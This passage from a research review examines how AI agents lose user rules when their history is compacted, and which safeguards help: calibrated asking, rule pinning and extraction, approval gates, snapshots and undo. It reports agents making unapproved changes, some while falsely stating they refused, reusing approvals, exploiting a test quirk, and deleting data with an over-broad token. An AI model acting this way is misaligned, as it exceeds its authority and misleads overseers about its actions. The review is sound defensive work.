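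A lower error rate requires much more calibration data. In the earlier example, a storage agent that stood to lose 1,000 points needed 99.9% confidence to skip a conclusive check. That means an error rate of 0.1%, which requires at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the agent has to ask every time.

The assumption about future cases is the hardest to meet. A cut-off calibrated on one company's drive may fail on another's, and one calibrated on full histories may fail after compaction. If the summary has dropped the user's rule, the model might give a forbidden deletion a probability of 0.99, so the agent wouldn't ask. The developer could calibrate on compacted histories instead, using the original rules to label the right answers. That would restore the guarantee on average, but forbidden deletions could still make up some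 or all of the permitted errors.

### Tracking the belief outside the model

Chattopadhayay and Halder instead recommend tracking the belief with a program outside the model, the Belief-State Engine. After each step, it works out how the state may have changed, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and shows the model only the updated probabilities.

They tested this with GPT-4o on the Tiger problem. In each game, the agent got one free reading at the start and could open only one door. One comparison agent saw only its latest reading, and another described its belief in words after each step.

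| | Latest reading only | Belief in words | Belief-State Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average score | −12.0 | −12.0 | +3.1 |
| 95% interval for the average | −25.8 to 1.8 | −25.8 to 1.8 | −4.4 to 8.2 |
| Average times it listened | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |

Both comparison agents opened a door after listening once in every game, although doing so at 85% confidence loses points on average. Describing its belief in words didn't make GPT-4o more careful. When given the actual probabilities, it usually listened again, although the prompt set no confidence threshold for opening a door.

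The evidence that the engine improves scores is weaker than the evidence that it makes the model more careful. Chattopadhayay and Halder claim that the engine's interval excludes zero, but their table shows that it includes zero. In a separate run of 25 games with the same settings, the model with the engine listened 1.28 times on average but won only 21 games, with an average score of −9.2. They ran only two of the six comparison methods listed in the abstract, and they didn't test an agent that keeps its full history, which is how most agents work.

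In a second test, on a simulated computer network with 64 possible states, the agent that described its belief in words had the highest average score (7.9, against −2.8 with the engine). The differences between the agents could be due to chance.

The engine needs a model that nobody could supply for a whole company drive. It might work for one narrow question, such as whether a folder is in use, if the developer has measured how often access logs lead to the wrong answer.

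### Do agents ask when they should?

Vijayvargiya and colleagues took 500 software problems from GitHub and had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions, removing most of the code and error messages. A simulated user answered questions using the full description. When the prompt required agents to ask, every model solved more of the shortened problems than it did without asking. When they asked, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of its rate with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 54%.

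In a second experiment, the agents got either a full or a shortened description and chose whether to ask questions. The table shows how often they failed to ask about a shortened description and how often they asked about a full one. The mild prompt allowed questions, and the strong prompt described them as critical to success.

| Model | Failed to ask: mild, strong | Asked needlessly: mild, strong |
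|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44%, 18% | 8%, 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81%, 10% | 0%, 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97%, 66% | 0%, 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31%, 94% | 30%, 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57%, 6% | 46%, 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |

For Sonnet 3.5 and Llama, stronger encouragement mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Only Sonnet 4 reduced both, which means it got better at telling the two kinds of description apart. The experiment counted questions only in the first three turns, so an agent that explored longer before asking would be counted as not asking.

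HiL-Bench lets agents ask questions at any point during a task. Its 300 tasks contain 1,131 gaps, including missing values, ambiguous terms and contradictory requirements. A simulated colleague supplies the missing information only if a question targets one of these gaps. The table gives the results for database tasks, where a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
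|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |

The models solved 67% to 85% of software tasks when they had full information and 1% to 9% when they had to ask for missing information. None asked about more than 37% of the gaps.

The benchmark's design makes these falls steeper than they would be in most ordinary work. Each task has three to five gaps, and an agent must resolve all of them to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of noticing each gap will notice all four in a typical task only 14% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also discarded tasks that agents could solve by guessing. The figures for individual gaps are a better guide to how well agents recognise what they don't know.

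An agent that notices a problem may still not ask about it. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures. In 45% of Claude's failures in one category, the agent had written in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The two GPT models more often relied on false beliefs without noticing any gap.

Timing matters too, because a question is of little use after the data has been deleted. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information, using 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through the session and Claude halfway through, which would be too late for an agent that deletes files early in a session.

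More recent models still rarely ask in some settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On tasks where the user wanted information, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked for clarification in more than 5% of runs (23.0% and 11.8%). Of the 609 questions from all models, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to the requirements. Some of the 53% may have been requests for confirmation, which can be useful before a deletion. On the same tasks, four models scored higher in runs where they asked a question than in runs where they didn't, and five scored lower.

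Training can improve an agent's decisions about when to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for questions about missing information and penalised irrelevant or repeated ones. The model then identified more of the missing information and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped it with software tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask when an answer is likely to be valuable. The agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases.

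### Does checking prevent harm?

Most of these tests measure whether agents recognise gaps or finish tasks. An agent that finishes more tasks after asking may also do less damage, but some failures are harmless, such as a wrong database query that only reads data. Ren and colleagues included requests that could be dangerous, such as putting a bowl in the microwave when one of the two bowls is metal, but their success rates don't separate dangerous mistakes from minor ones.

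An agent can also succeed by a lucky guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 successful runs in which agents had to pick the item a user meant. The reviewers recorded whether a reply or an observation had established which item was meant before the agent chose, or whether at least two plausible items remained. By that standard, a storage agent that deleted the right folder without checking would not get full credit.

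*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests harm more directly. Its system, AMV-Guard, intercepts any action that would change something and lists the facts the action depends on. It estimates how likely each remembered fact is to be wrong, then decides whether to check the fact, let the action proceed or decline. The decision depends on the stakes, so a remembered address may be good enough for sending printed documents, for example, but not for sending something valuable.

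Surprisingly, their formula implies that an agent should skip an unreliable check when the stakes are high enough. Suppose the storage agent is 95% sure that a folder is a spare copy. Leaving the folder alone loses 10 points, and a single check loses 1 point and is right 85% of the time. The agent should delete the folder at once if a mistake would lose less than about 67 points, and check first if it would lose between 67 and about 950. Above that, it should leave the folder alone without checking, because even a favourable result would leave too much risk to justify the check. A conclusive check would be worthwhile however high the stakes.

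In the test, an agent stored facts in memory and later acted from them. In most cases, the researchers changed the environment in between. They ran each of the 640 cases three times and used software to assess the harm from the final state.

| Method | Runs with harm | Actions allowed | Tasks completed | Average checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 69% | 100% | 68% | 0 |
| Check everything first | 28% | 63% | 75% | 1.98 |
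| Fixed checking policy | 7% | 39% | 72% | 1.84 |
| AMV-Guard | 7% | 44% | 74% | 1.22 |

Checking everything still left harm in 28% of runs, probably because some checks gave wrong answers and some facts couldn't be checked. The last two methods prevented more harm by declining more often. They still completed most tasks, perhaps because the agent could propose a corrected action after a rejection. AMV-Guard weighed the value of each check, so it used fewer resources than the fixed policy, but it was no safer. Because the test had so many planted changes, the 69% doesn't predict results in everyday use, though the comparison between methods is fair.

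*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) gives a reason to judge harm by checking the environment instead of what the agent writes. Khurdi compared databases before and after 2,128 runs with nine models. One task required the agent to stop before making a change that a review board had not yet approved. Claude Opus 4.6 made the change in 5 of 32 runs, so a single test run would have missed the problem 84% of the time. Models from one family made the change while stating that they had refused. Similarly, the inbox agent described earlier asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step, so a benchmark that only counted questions would have given it credit for asking.

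### Where asking falls short

An agent that asks too often wastes time that it was supposed to save its user. Even in the HiL-Bench result with the highest precision, more than 40% of questions addressed none of the missing information. An agent can ask less often by inspecting first and by grouping its questions. The storage agent could show its user one list of 200 old folders, with sizes and last access dates, instead of asking 200 times. An agent can also ask only before actions that would be hard to undo.

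The user may not know the answer. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V2 asked about implementation details that the person reporting the problem often couldn't have known. The simulated user replied that it didn't have the information, but a real user might guess. On *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task, and runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the rest. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly.

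An agent should therefore treat an answer as evidence that could be wrong. Suppose the storage agent thinks a folder is equally likely to be a spare copy or not, and the folder's owner is right nine times out of ten. If the owner replies "it's a spare copy", the agent's confidence rises to 0.90, slightly below the 0.909 it needs before deleting. The wording of a question matters for the same reason. Crane didn't know what his token could do, so he might well have said yes if the PocketOS agent had asked to use it. He would have been much more likely to catch the mistake if the agent had asked for permission to delete the volume.

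Asking is least reliable when compaction has removed a standing rule, because the agent may see nothing to ask about. Its confidence is high, so a confidence threshold doesn't trigger a question. The Belief-State Engine doesn't help either unless its designer included the user's wishes among the possible states. AMV-Guard examines every action that changes something, however confident the agent is, but it takes the facts to check from the action, the plan, the tool's description and the agent's memory. If the user's rule is missing from all of these, nothing prompts AMV-Guard to check for it.

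An agent that asks before every deletion doesn't need to suspect that it has lost a user's rule, but it also interrupts users who never set one. If the harness stores the full transcript, the agent could instead search the user's messages for limits on deletion before each deletion. This interrupts nobody, but the instruction to search also has to survive compaction.

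## How can rules survive when the history is shortened?

An agent usually can't detect that it has lost a rule, so a remedy has to act before or during compaction. The simplest remedies still rely on the compactor to keep the rule. More reliable ones store the rule where the compactor can't change it.

### Asking the compactor to keep rules

The simplest remedy, telling the compactor to keep the user's rules, was not enough in the ProgramBench runs. By the tenth compaction, the summaries omitted about two of the three rules on average.

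Wang and colleagues added an instruction to the general prompt to preserve every lasting constraint from the user, state each one explicitly and keep its conditions. On chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Compliance after compaction rose from about 55% to 66% and 71%, respectively, still far below the roughly 95% the agent reached when the rule came right before the question. Even with the added instruction, the model still has to find one sentence among about 128 old conversations.

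Users can help a rule survive by repeating it. When gpt-oss-120b compacted chats with the general prompt, retention rose quickly over the first ten repetitions of a rule and levelled off at about thirty. Few people would repeat a rule that often, and any remaining loss still compounds with each compaction.

### Putting rules where the harness does not compact

Many harnesses never compact the system message, a block of instructions that the developer places at the start of every prompt. Chen gave three models the same five organisational rules through different channels and then compacted the history. Compaction did not raise violations when the rule was in the system message, but it raised them by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory, and by 33 when it came from a tool.

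Rules in the system message survive only because the harness copies the message back word for word. A harness that summarised it could lose a rule. Usually only the developer can write in the system message, but the storage agent's user gives rules in conversation, often after the work has begun.

A harness can also keep the oldest turn word for word along with the most recent ones. In Chen's tests, agents never broke a rule with this kind of compaction, but they did 26% of the time with ordinary summaries and 38% of the time when the harness kept only recent turns. Chen always put the rule at the start of the session, so the result provides little evidence about rules that the user adds later. Keeping the oldest turn can also preserve a rule after the user withdraws it, because the summary may omit the withdrawal.

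### Clearing tool results instead of summarising

A harness can often free up context without changing or removing anything the user wrote. In the earlier example of an agent comparing eight long documents, clearing all the file contents would have left about 12,400 tokens, including the user's full instructions.

In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), Lindenbauer and colleagues compared coding agents whose harness replaced old tool outputs with a placeholder to agents that worked from summaries. According to Salle and colleagues' description of the study, the agents with placeholders solved as many GitHub problems at lower cost. Both harnesses kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose a rule stated there. Sandlund, in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), also calls the two methods competitive, but notes that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI summarise by default.

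Salle and colleagues tested clearing on much longer tasks. Their harness kept about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output and cleared the rest whenever that would free at least 20,000 tokens. On PaperBench, scores stayed close to those with summaries alone. The harness still had to summarise eventually, because the dialogue and the agent's own writing kept growing. Clearing also does little for chats, which contain few tool results, and it can delete a rule that arrived as a tool result, such as one in a policy file the agent opened.

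These comparisons measured how well agents finished their tasks. They don't show how many rules survived.

### Saving the full history to disk

Before compacting, a harness can write the whole history to a file and give the file's location in the summary, so that in principle nothing is lost. Salle and colleagues tried this with all messages, tool calls and results. On PaperBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as with ordinary summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse, scoring about 0.24 instead of 0.38, perhaps because reading the old history filled its context again.

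A saved history helps an agent that knows something is missing, for example because it needs a file path that the summary left out. But an agent can carry on without noticing that a prohibition is missing, so the storage agent has no reason to reread the message in which the user asked it to wait.

The harness could read the file itself and put every user message back into the prompt after each compaction. This would often take little space, because the user sent about nine messages in 100,000 tokens in Wang and colleagues' tool-use histories, and only one in the research histories. It would also preserve the user's changes of mind in order. It would work badly for the chats, where the user sent about 257 messages, so there the harness has to pick out the ones that contain rules.

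### Pinning

Chen's remedy, Constraint Pinning, has four steps:

1. Detect: the harness identifies text that sets a standing rule.
2. Store: it saves the exact words in a buffer outside the history.
3. Reinsert: after each compaction, it copies the buffer into the new prompt.
4. Check: it confirms that the new prompt still implies every stored rule.

Every copy comes from the stored original, so losses can't compound from one compaction to the next. An error in the first step persists, though, because the harness can't reinsert a rule it never detected.

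With pinning, none of the seven models Chen tested broke a rule in 189 episodes. After ordinary compaction, they broke rules in 30% of episodes. A larger run with five of the models and pinning also had no violations. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, so even 20 rules of that length would take up less than 1% of a 100,000-token history.

An agent can avoid every violation by refusing to do anything, so Chen also tested permitted versions of the same actions, such as emailing someone inside the company or buying something below the spending limit. Agents with the pinned rule completed 99% of 84 such requests. Agents with the rule in an uncompressed history completed 90%, so pinning the rule may also help an agent recognise what is allowed. The tests covered only seven kinds of permitted action.

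Santos-Grueiro's *Ghost in the Context* (2026) presents a similar design, SafeContext, which Chen describes as an independent version of pinning. The paper attributes the failure to rules competing with ordinary text for the same limited space. Its mechanism, ControlCapsule, showed no measured advantage over copying the active rules back exactly and running a check before the agent acts. This favors the simple design, at least when all the active rules fit.

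Detecting the rules is the hard part. Chen's method requires a rule that the harness can quote, and the 0% result applies to rules the harness has already stored.

### Extracting rules from the user's messages

Wang and colleagues used a separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to detect rules. After each user message, the model receives that message, the assistant's previous reply and a registry of the rules found so far. It uses the assistant's reply only to interpret phrases such as "do that from now on", and the registry only to avoid duplicates.

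The extractor checks whether each instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If it clearly would, the extractor adds a one-sentence version to the registry, with a short quotation as evidence. Otherwise, it discards the instruction. The harness appends the registry to every new summary.

The table compares this with the average of the six compactors tested at 100,000 tokens. The last column gives compliance when the tester restated the rule after compaction.

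| History | Rules kept: summary | Rules kept: registry | Compliance: summary | Compliance: summary and registry | Compliance: rule restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

The extractor does much better than a compactor because its task is much easier. It reads one message at a time and looks for one thing, whereas a compactor has to condense 100,000 tokens into a few hundred. The extractor took at most 13 seconds to process all the user messages in a chat history.

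The test also suited the extractor unusually well. The extractor has to judge whether an instruction lasts, and the planted rules began with "For the rest of this session", which makes that nearly explicit. The rule from the inbox experiment, "Don't act until I tell you to", has no such phrase, so a model might treat it as part of the current task and discard it. The figures count the planted rules that the extractor caught, but not the one-off requests that it recorded as permanent rules.

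The extractor missed rules about actions more often than any other type. It found 88.2% of them on average and 82.7% in chats, compared with 97.1% of preferences such as using metric units. Under the assumptions used earlier in this report, an agent must retain about 98% of rules for deleting without asking to be as good as asking. At 88.2%, deleting whenever the registry shows no rule would be worth about −1.9 points, so the storage agent should still ask before it deletes.

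### Sorting every line by type

An extractor limited to user messages will miss a rule in a project file or a company policy. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead classify every line of an agent's stored knowledge as a constraint, a procedure, a belief, a preference or a past event. Their compactor, TypeCompact, then treats each type differently:

1. It copies constraints and procedures unchanged.
2. If these alone exceed the space available, it stops and returns a warning.
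3. Otherwise it uses the remaining space for shortened beliefs and preferences, and replaces past events with brief placeholders.
4. A fixed program looks for the core of each constraint in the result, restores any that are missing, and returns a warning if they don't fit.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared TypeCompact with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of their language-model compactors, on 20 sets of instructions from GitHub. They also built their own version of MaRS, an earlier method that ranks all lines on a single scale of usefulness and doesn't guarantee that any line will be kept.

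| Length after compaction | Constraints kept: Sonnet 4.6 | Constraints kept: MaRS version | Constraints kept: TypeCompact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 99% | 100% |
| 25% | 39% | 75% | 95% |
| 10% | 24% | 43% | 80% |

After five rounds of halving, TypeCompact had kept 96% of the constraints and Sonnet had kept 10%. These figures count only the lines that the classifier had marked as constraints, which are exactly the lines TypeCompact copies. TypeCompact's score therefore shows how many of the marked lines fitted, not whether the classifier found every rule.

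The warnings matter when there are many rules and little space. In a small group of files dense with constraints and procedures, TypeCompact returned a warning in 28% of cases. When the researchers removed the final check, the method appeared to keep everything but lost 57% of the constraints on average.

Protecting rules also leaves less room for facts. In a larger test that shortened the history to 50% of its length, TypeCompact kept half of the beliefs, while three simple methods of cutting text kept 64% to 75%. The storage agent needs a belief such as "the payroll program reads the backup folder" as much as any rule.

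The classifier that Zerhoudi and colleagues recommend, SafetyMargin, is meant to catch such lines. It asks whether some action would become more dangerous if the line disappeared. For a line i in the stored knowledge K, the margin is

maxₐ [ P(unsafe | a, K without i) − P(unsafe | a, K) ]

where a ranges over possible actions. Nobody calculates these probabilities. GPT-5.4-mini estimates the margin as a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 marks the line as a constraint.

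The researchers wrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms. SafetyMargin caught 90% of those phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", while GPT-5.4-mini caught 62% when simply prompted to classify each line. However, SafetyMargin missed 4% to 10% of the rules in the other forms, all of which the simpler method caught. About half of the safety sentences in a sample of American drug labels were phrased as facts.

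In 200 invented medical cases, an agent using TypeCompact took the right action 97% of the time, compared with 92.5% for an agent using Sonnet's summaries. But an agent given only the first part of the text scored 98%, and the difference between that and TypeCompact's score could be chance. Simple truncation may work just as well when the important lines come first.

### A session in which a rule changes

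Users revise and withdraw rules, but Wang and colleagues describe an extractor that only adds entries to the registry. The following invented session shows what can happen when the storage agent's user changes an instruction.

| User's message | Registry that only adds entries | Registry that can also change them |
|---|---|---|
| "Free up space, but don't delete anything until I confirm, and leave the legal team's files alone." | Adds rule 1 (wait for confirmation) and rule 2 (leave legal files) | Adds the same two rules |
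| "List the ten largest folders first." | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
| "Yes, delete the old video archive." | Adds nothing | Records permission for that folder only |
| "From now on, you needn't ask about folders under 1 GB." | Adds rule 3 and leaves rule 1 as it was | Limits rule 1 to folders of 1 GB or more |
| "Legal has finished, so treat their files like the rest." | Leaves rule 2 in force | Marks rule 2 as revoked |

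The harness now compacts the history. In the first version, the agent receives three rules: wait for confirmation before any deletion, small folders need no confirmation, and leave the legal team's files alone. It has to guess whether the small-folder rule overrides the first rule, and it will never touch the legal files. Both errors annoy the user but don't destroy anything.

The same fault is dangerous when the old entry is a permission. Suppose the user first tells the agent not to ask for confirmation and later says "ask me first from now on". If the extractor misses the second message, the harness will reinsert the outdated permission after every compaction, whereas ordinary compaction might have dropped it. If the extractor missed such reversals as often as it missed other action rules, this would happen to about one in eight revoked permissions.

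To avoid this, a registry should record each rule in the user's exact words, along with who said it and when, what it covers, what would end it, and whether it is still in force. A paraphrase could easily turn "don't delete until I confirm" into "never delete". The program that maintains the registry also has to compare each new message with the existing entries, which is harder than looking for new rules, and it will sometimes revoke the wrong one. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that a person check the marked constraints once. The storage agent's user could similarly read a list of five or ten rules whenever it changes.

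### Limits of keeping the text

Users never state some rules in text. If an agent archives a folder three times and the user moves it back each time, the user probably wants the agent to leave it alone, but the harness has no sentence to pin. Chen leaves such implicit rules out of scope. An extractor could try to infer them, but it might add restrictions the user never intended.

Other rules need information about where they apply. In an example from Zerhoudi and colleagues, a rule about changing a live database appears in the database section of a file but applies to the whole project. A harness that splits the file among several prompts has to copy the rule into each relevant one. Across 200 sets of instructions, splitting by length separated at least one rule from something it governed in 93% of the sets, and splitting by topic did so in 40%. Copying the rules removed the problem and increased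 the amount of text by 14.5% on average. Most files needed no extra text, but one more than tripled in length.

Even when the agent can see the rule, it has to decide whether the rule covers a particular case. *Ghost in the Context* gives the example of a model that must judge whether a requested cleanup is authorised for the current record. Similarly, if the storage agent has been told "Leave the legal team's files alone" and finds a contract in the sales folder, it must decide whether the instruction applies.

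Rules also accumulate if nobody removes them, and they may come to contradict one another. Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 others and saw no violations in 60 episodes, so a moderate number of rules doesn't necessarily distract the agent. However, the other 15 were irrelevant to the request, and conflicting rules are a harder test. An agent can also break a pinned rule when text in the recent history falsely claims the authority to lift it.

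Finally, an agent may not obey a rule that the harness has kept. The inbox experiment gives a rough idea of how much this matters, with deletions in 13% of sessions when the user restated the rule and 37% when it was missing. If a registry kept 88.2% of such rules, the rate of unauthorised deletion would be about

0.882 × 0.13 + 0.118 × 0.37 ≈ 0.16

A registry would roughly halve the violation rate from the 30% seen without one. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining violations would come from sessions where the rule was in the prompt. Even a registry that caught every rule would leave the rate at 13%.

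## What do approval gates, snapshots and undo protect?

Agents sometimes break a rule that is still in the prompt, so a harness also needs controls outside the model that can stop or reverse an action. Developers often call these controls checkpoints, but they also use that word for a feature that doesn't limit harm.

### Three meanings of "checkpoint"

- An approval gate holds an action until a person or a separate check allows it.
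- A snapshot is a saved copy of the environment, such as a set of files or a database, which the harness can restore later.
- A progress checkpoint saves the agent's own history and its place in the task. LangGraph, for example, uses these to recover an interrupted session or branch off from an earlier point, according to *MatOS* (2026).

A progress checkpoint helps the agent finish its work but protects nothing outside the agent. As Shah and Kathrotia point out, removing turns from a prompt does not undo a file write or a request already sent. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, crashes, and resumes from a progress checkpoint saved just before the payment. Its history contains no record of the payment, so it pays again.

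Agents can reuse approvals in the same way. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which agents carried out a single approved action several times when they retried, delegated or resumed after a crash. To prevent this, the harness had to record in permanent storage how many times the agent had used each approval.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each destructive step has a 1% chance of destroying something the company needs, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one loss in 50 steps is

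1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

Over 200 steps it is 87%. The table shows what two controls would do to the figure for 50 steps, using invented success rates.

| Control | Risk of lasting loss per step | Risk over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 39% |
| An approval gate that stops 80% of mistakes | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| A snapshot that reverses 90% of mistakes | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.02% | 1.0% |

Real mistakes tend to cluster. An agent that has misunderstood what "backup" means on one drive may delete twenty live folders in a row. Clustering means that fewer sessions contain a loss, but those sessions lose much more. Controls can also fail on the same mistake, which would make the last row too optimistic. For example, the mistakes an approver overlooks may also be the ones nobody notices until the snapshot has expired.

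### Can the action be undone?

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, sorts actions into those the agent can reverse exactly, such as moving a folder, those it can only compensate for with a second action, such as refunding a payment, and those that are irreversible. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that rents a cloud server and then fails a later check. Restoring the agent's local files won't stop the rental, so the harness has to tell the provider to shut the server down.

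*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early design for a harness with undo. It paired each action with an undo action, supplied by the developer or written by the model. For files and databases, the harness first tested model-written pairs in an isolated container. For online services, it kept a record of which undo actions had worked, so that the model would make each mistake at most once, but a single mistake could still delete the only copy of something.

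When an action could not be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX limited the damage by restricting what the agent could access. An agent that had to send a Slack message received the user's Slack password but not their bank password. The token that the PocketOS agent found had no such limit. Patil and colleagues described GoEX's design but did not measure how much harm it prevented.

A harness can also replace an action with a safer one. It can move a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it, or copy an email before the agent deletes it. For the storage agent, the backup has to be on a different drive, because moving files within the same drive frees no space.

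Researchers have also trained agents to estimate reversibility from experience. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), a model learns to predict which of two events from a recorded run came first, which doesn't require anyone to label the actions. If the order is easy to predict, as with a whole vase and a broken one, something irreversible probably happened in between. The order is hard to predict for a door that can be opened and closed repeatedly, which suggests that the change is reversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes this method for considering only a fixed stretch of time, which hides actions that take longer to reverse, and for applying one threshold to every situation.

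These methods are for agents that learn by trial and error, and they would be harder to apply to a company's drive. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* notes that judging whether an action can be reversed takes a working knowledge of the environment, which such agents usually lack. The storage agent could learn from past sessions that people often restore folders from the recycle bin, but not that this folder is too large for the bin.

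### A database deletion, step by step

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete customers who have ordered nothing for five years. A query finds 4,112 of them. A careful harness would take the agent through these steps:

1. **Classify the action.** Once the database has saved the deletion, only a separate backup can reverse it. The newest one is from last night.
2. **Preview the effects.** The harness opens a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all. It runs the deletion, counts the rows that disappear from every table, and cancels the transaction. The deletion would remove 4,112 customers and also 61,300 invoices, because this database deletes a customer's invoices along with the customer. The agent rewrites the job to move the invoices to an archive first.
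3. **Get approval.** At four o'clock, the manager sees the new counts, a sample of the customers and the age of the backup. She approves.
4. **Take a snapshot.** The harness copies the affected tables to storage that the agent has no permission to change, and checks that it can read the copy.
5. **Recheck the facts.** The deletion runs at midnight, when the shop is quiet. Three customers on the list have ordered something since four o'clock. The harness includes the five-year condition in the deletion command itself, so the database tests it at the moment of deletion and spares all three.
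6. **Act.** The database deletes 4,109 customers inside a new transaction. Other programs still see the old data.
7. **Verify.** The harness confirms that every deleted customer was on the approved list and that all the invoices are in the archive.
8. **Commit or roll back.** If the checks pass, the harness commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it cancels the transaction and the database returns to its earlier state.

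The approval in step 3 covers a specific list of customers. The harness can go ahead if customers have been removed from that list, but it should request approval again if any have been added.

The harness could instead hold the first transaction open until the manager decides. GoEX offers this option, which guarantees an exact undo, but other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish, which might be acceptable for a minute but not until midnight.

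Cancelling a transaction undoes only changes to the database. If the company's software also emails each deleted customer, the harness has to hold those emails until after step 8, because cancelling the transaction can't recall emails already sent.

### Checking a whole task before it takes effect

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the database transaction to everything an agent does in a task. It puts the agent's local changes in a private copy and holds messages and other outside effects in an outbox. At the end of the task, it examines all of them together, then either applies the changes and releases the outbox or discards both.

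Reviewing an agent's steps together can catch problems that no single step reveals. For example, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a password, summarises them, and prepares a message to the engineers. Reading logs and sending a message are both normal, but the message may now contain the password, and an approver who sees each step separately has no way to know.

Cordon's commit rule requires the changes to be valid under the user's current intent, the agent's current authority and the current policy. If a manager withdraws permission after the agent makes its changes but before it commits them, the commit should fail. This works only if the runtime has an accurate record of what the user currently wants. If that record came from a summary that had lost a rule, changes that break the rule would pass the check. Whether a folder is still empty needs a separate check just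 before the commit.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent broke the policy in all 45. Existing defences that they adapted for the test stopped 14 of the violations before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. Since every task contained a violation, this test doesn't show how often Cordon would block legitimate work, but on two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

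### Undoing a failed repair

Undo can also make an agent more capable, because it lets the agent try something, see that it failed, and start again from the same place. STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services, works this way. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measure how badly a service is doing with a severity score

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees, L the number of unhealthy machines, and each w a positive weight. STRATUS records the state of the service, runs up to 20 commands, and measures μ again. If μ is no higher than before, it keeps the changes. If μ has risen, it restores the recorded state. It rejects commands that it has no way to undo, and only one agent may change the service at a time. Under these conditions, μ after an attempt can never exceed its starting value, provided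 that undo restores the old state exactly.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud. It solved 2 when allowed only one attempt at each problem, and 3 when it could retry but not undo the failed attempt first. Most of the gain therefore came from combining retries with undo, though 13 problems is a small sample. On a second set of 18 problems it solved 9, but in eight problems it relied on a quirk of the test, in which restarting a component made the fault disappear. A restart would not fix faults such as a wrong setting.

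The guarantee still allows two kinds of harm. Severity can rise during an attempt, as in one example where it goes from 12 to 18 before falling to 9, and customers would be affected by the increase. The score also reflects only what the monitoring detects. If a repair deleted the payroll program's data on a Monday, the score would not rise until the program failed on Friday, so STRATUS would keep the change. Its ban on irreversible commands is meant to prevent such a deletion, but Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may not recognise every destructive command.

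Real services may differ from these test environments in other ways too. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found that the evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. It found one study of agent applications in live use.

### Letting the agent see what it changed

Agents often don't notice the harm they cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In the reports that recorded whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were permanent. In 28 reports, compaction had removed an instruction from the agent's context. People are more likely to report a disaster than a near miss,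 so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

The proposed remedy, YoloFS, is a file system that stages an agent's changes, holding them apart from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, but it can't commit its own changes.

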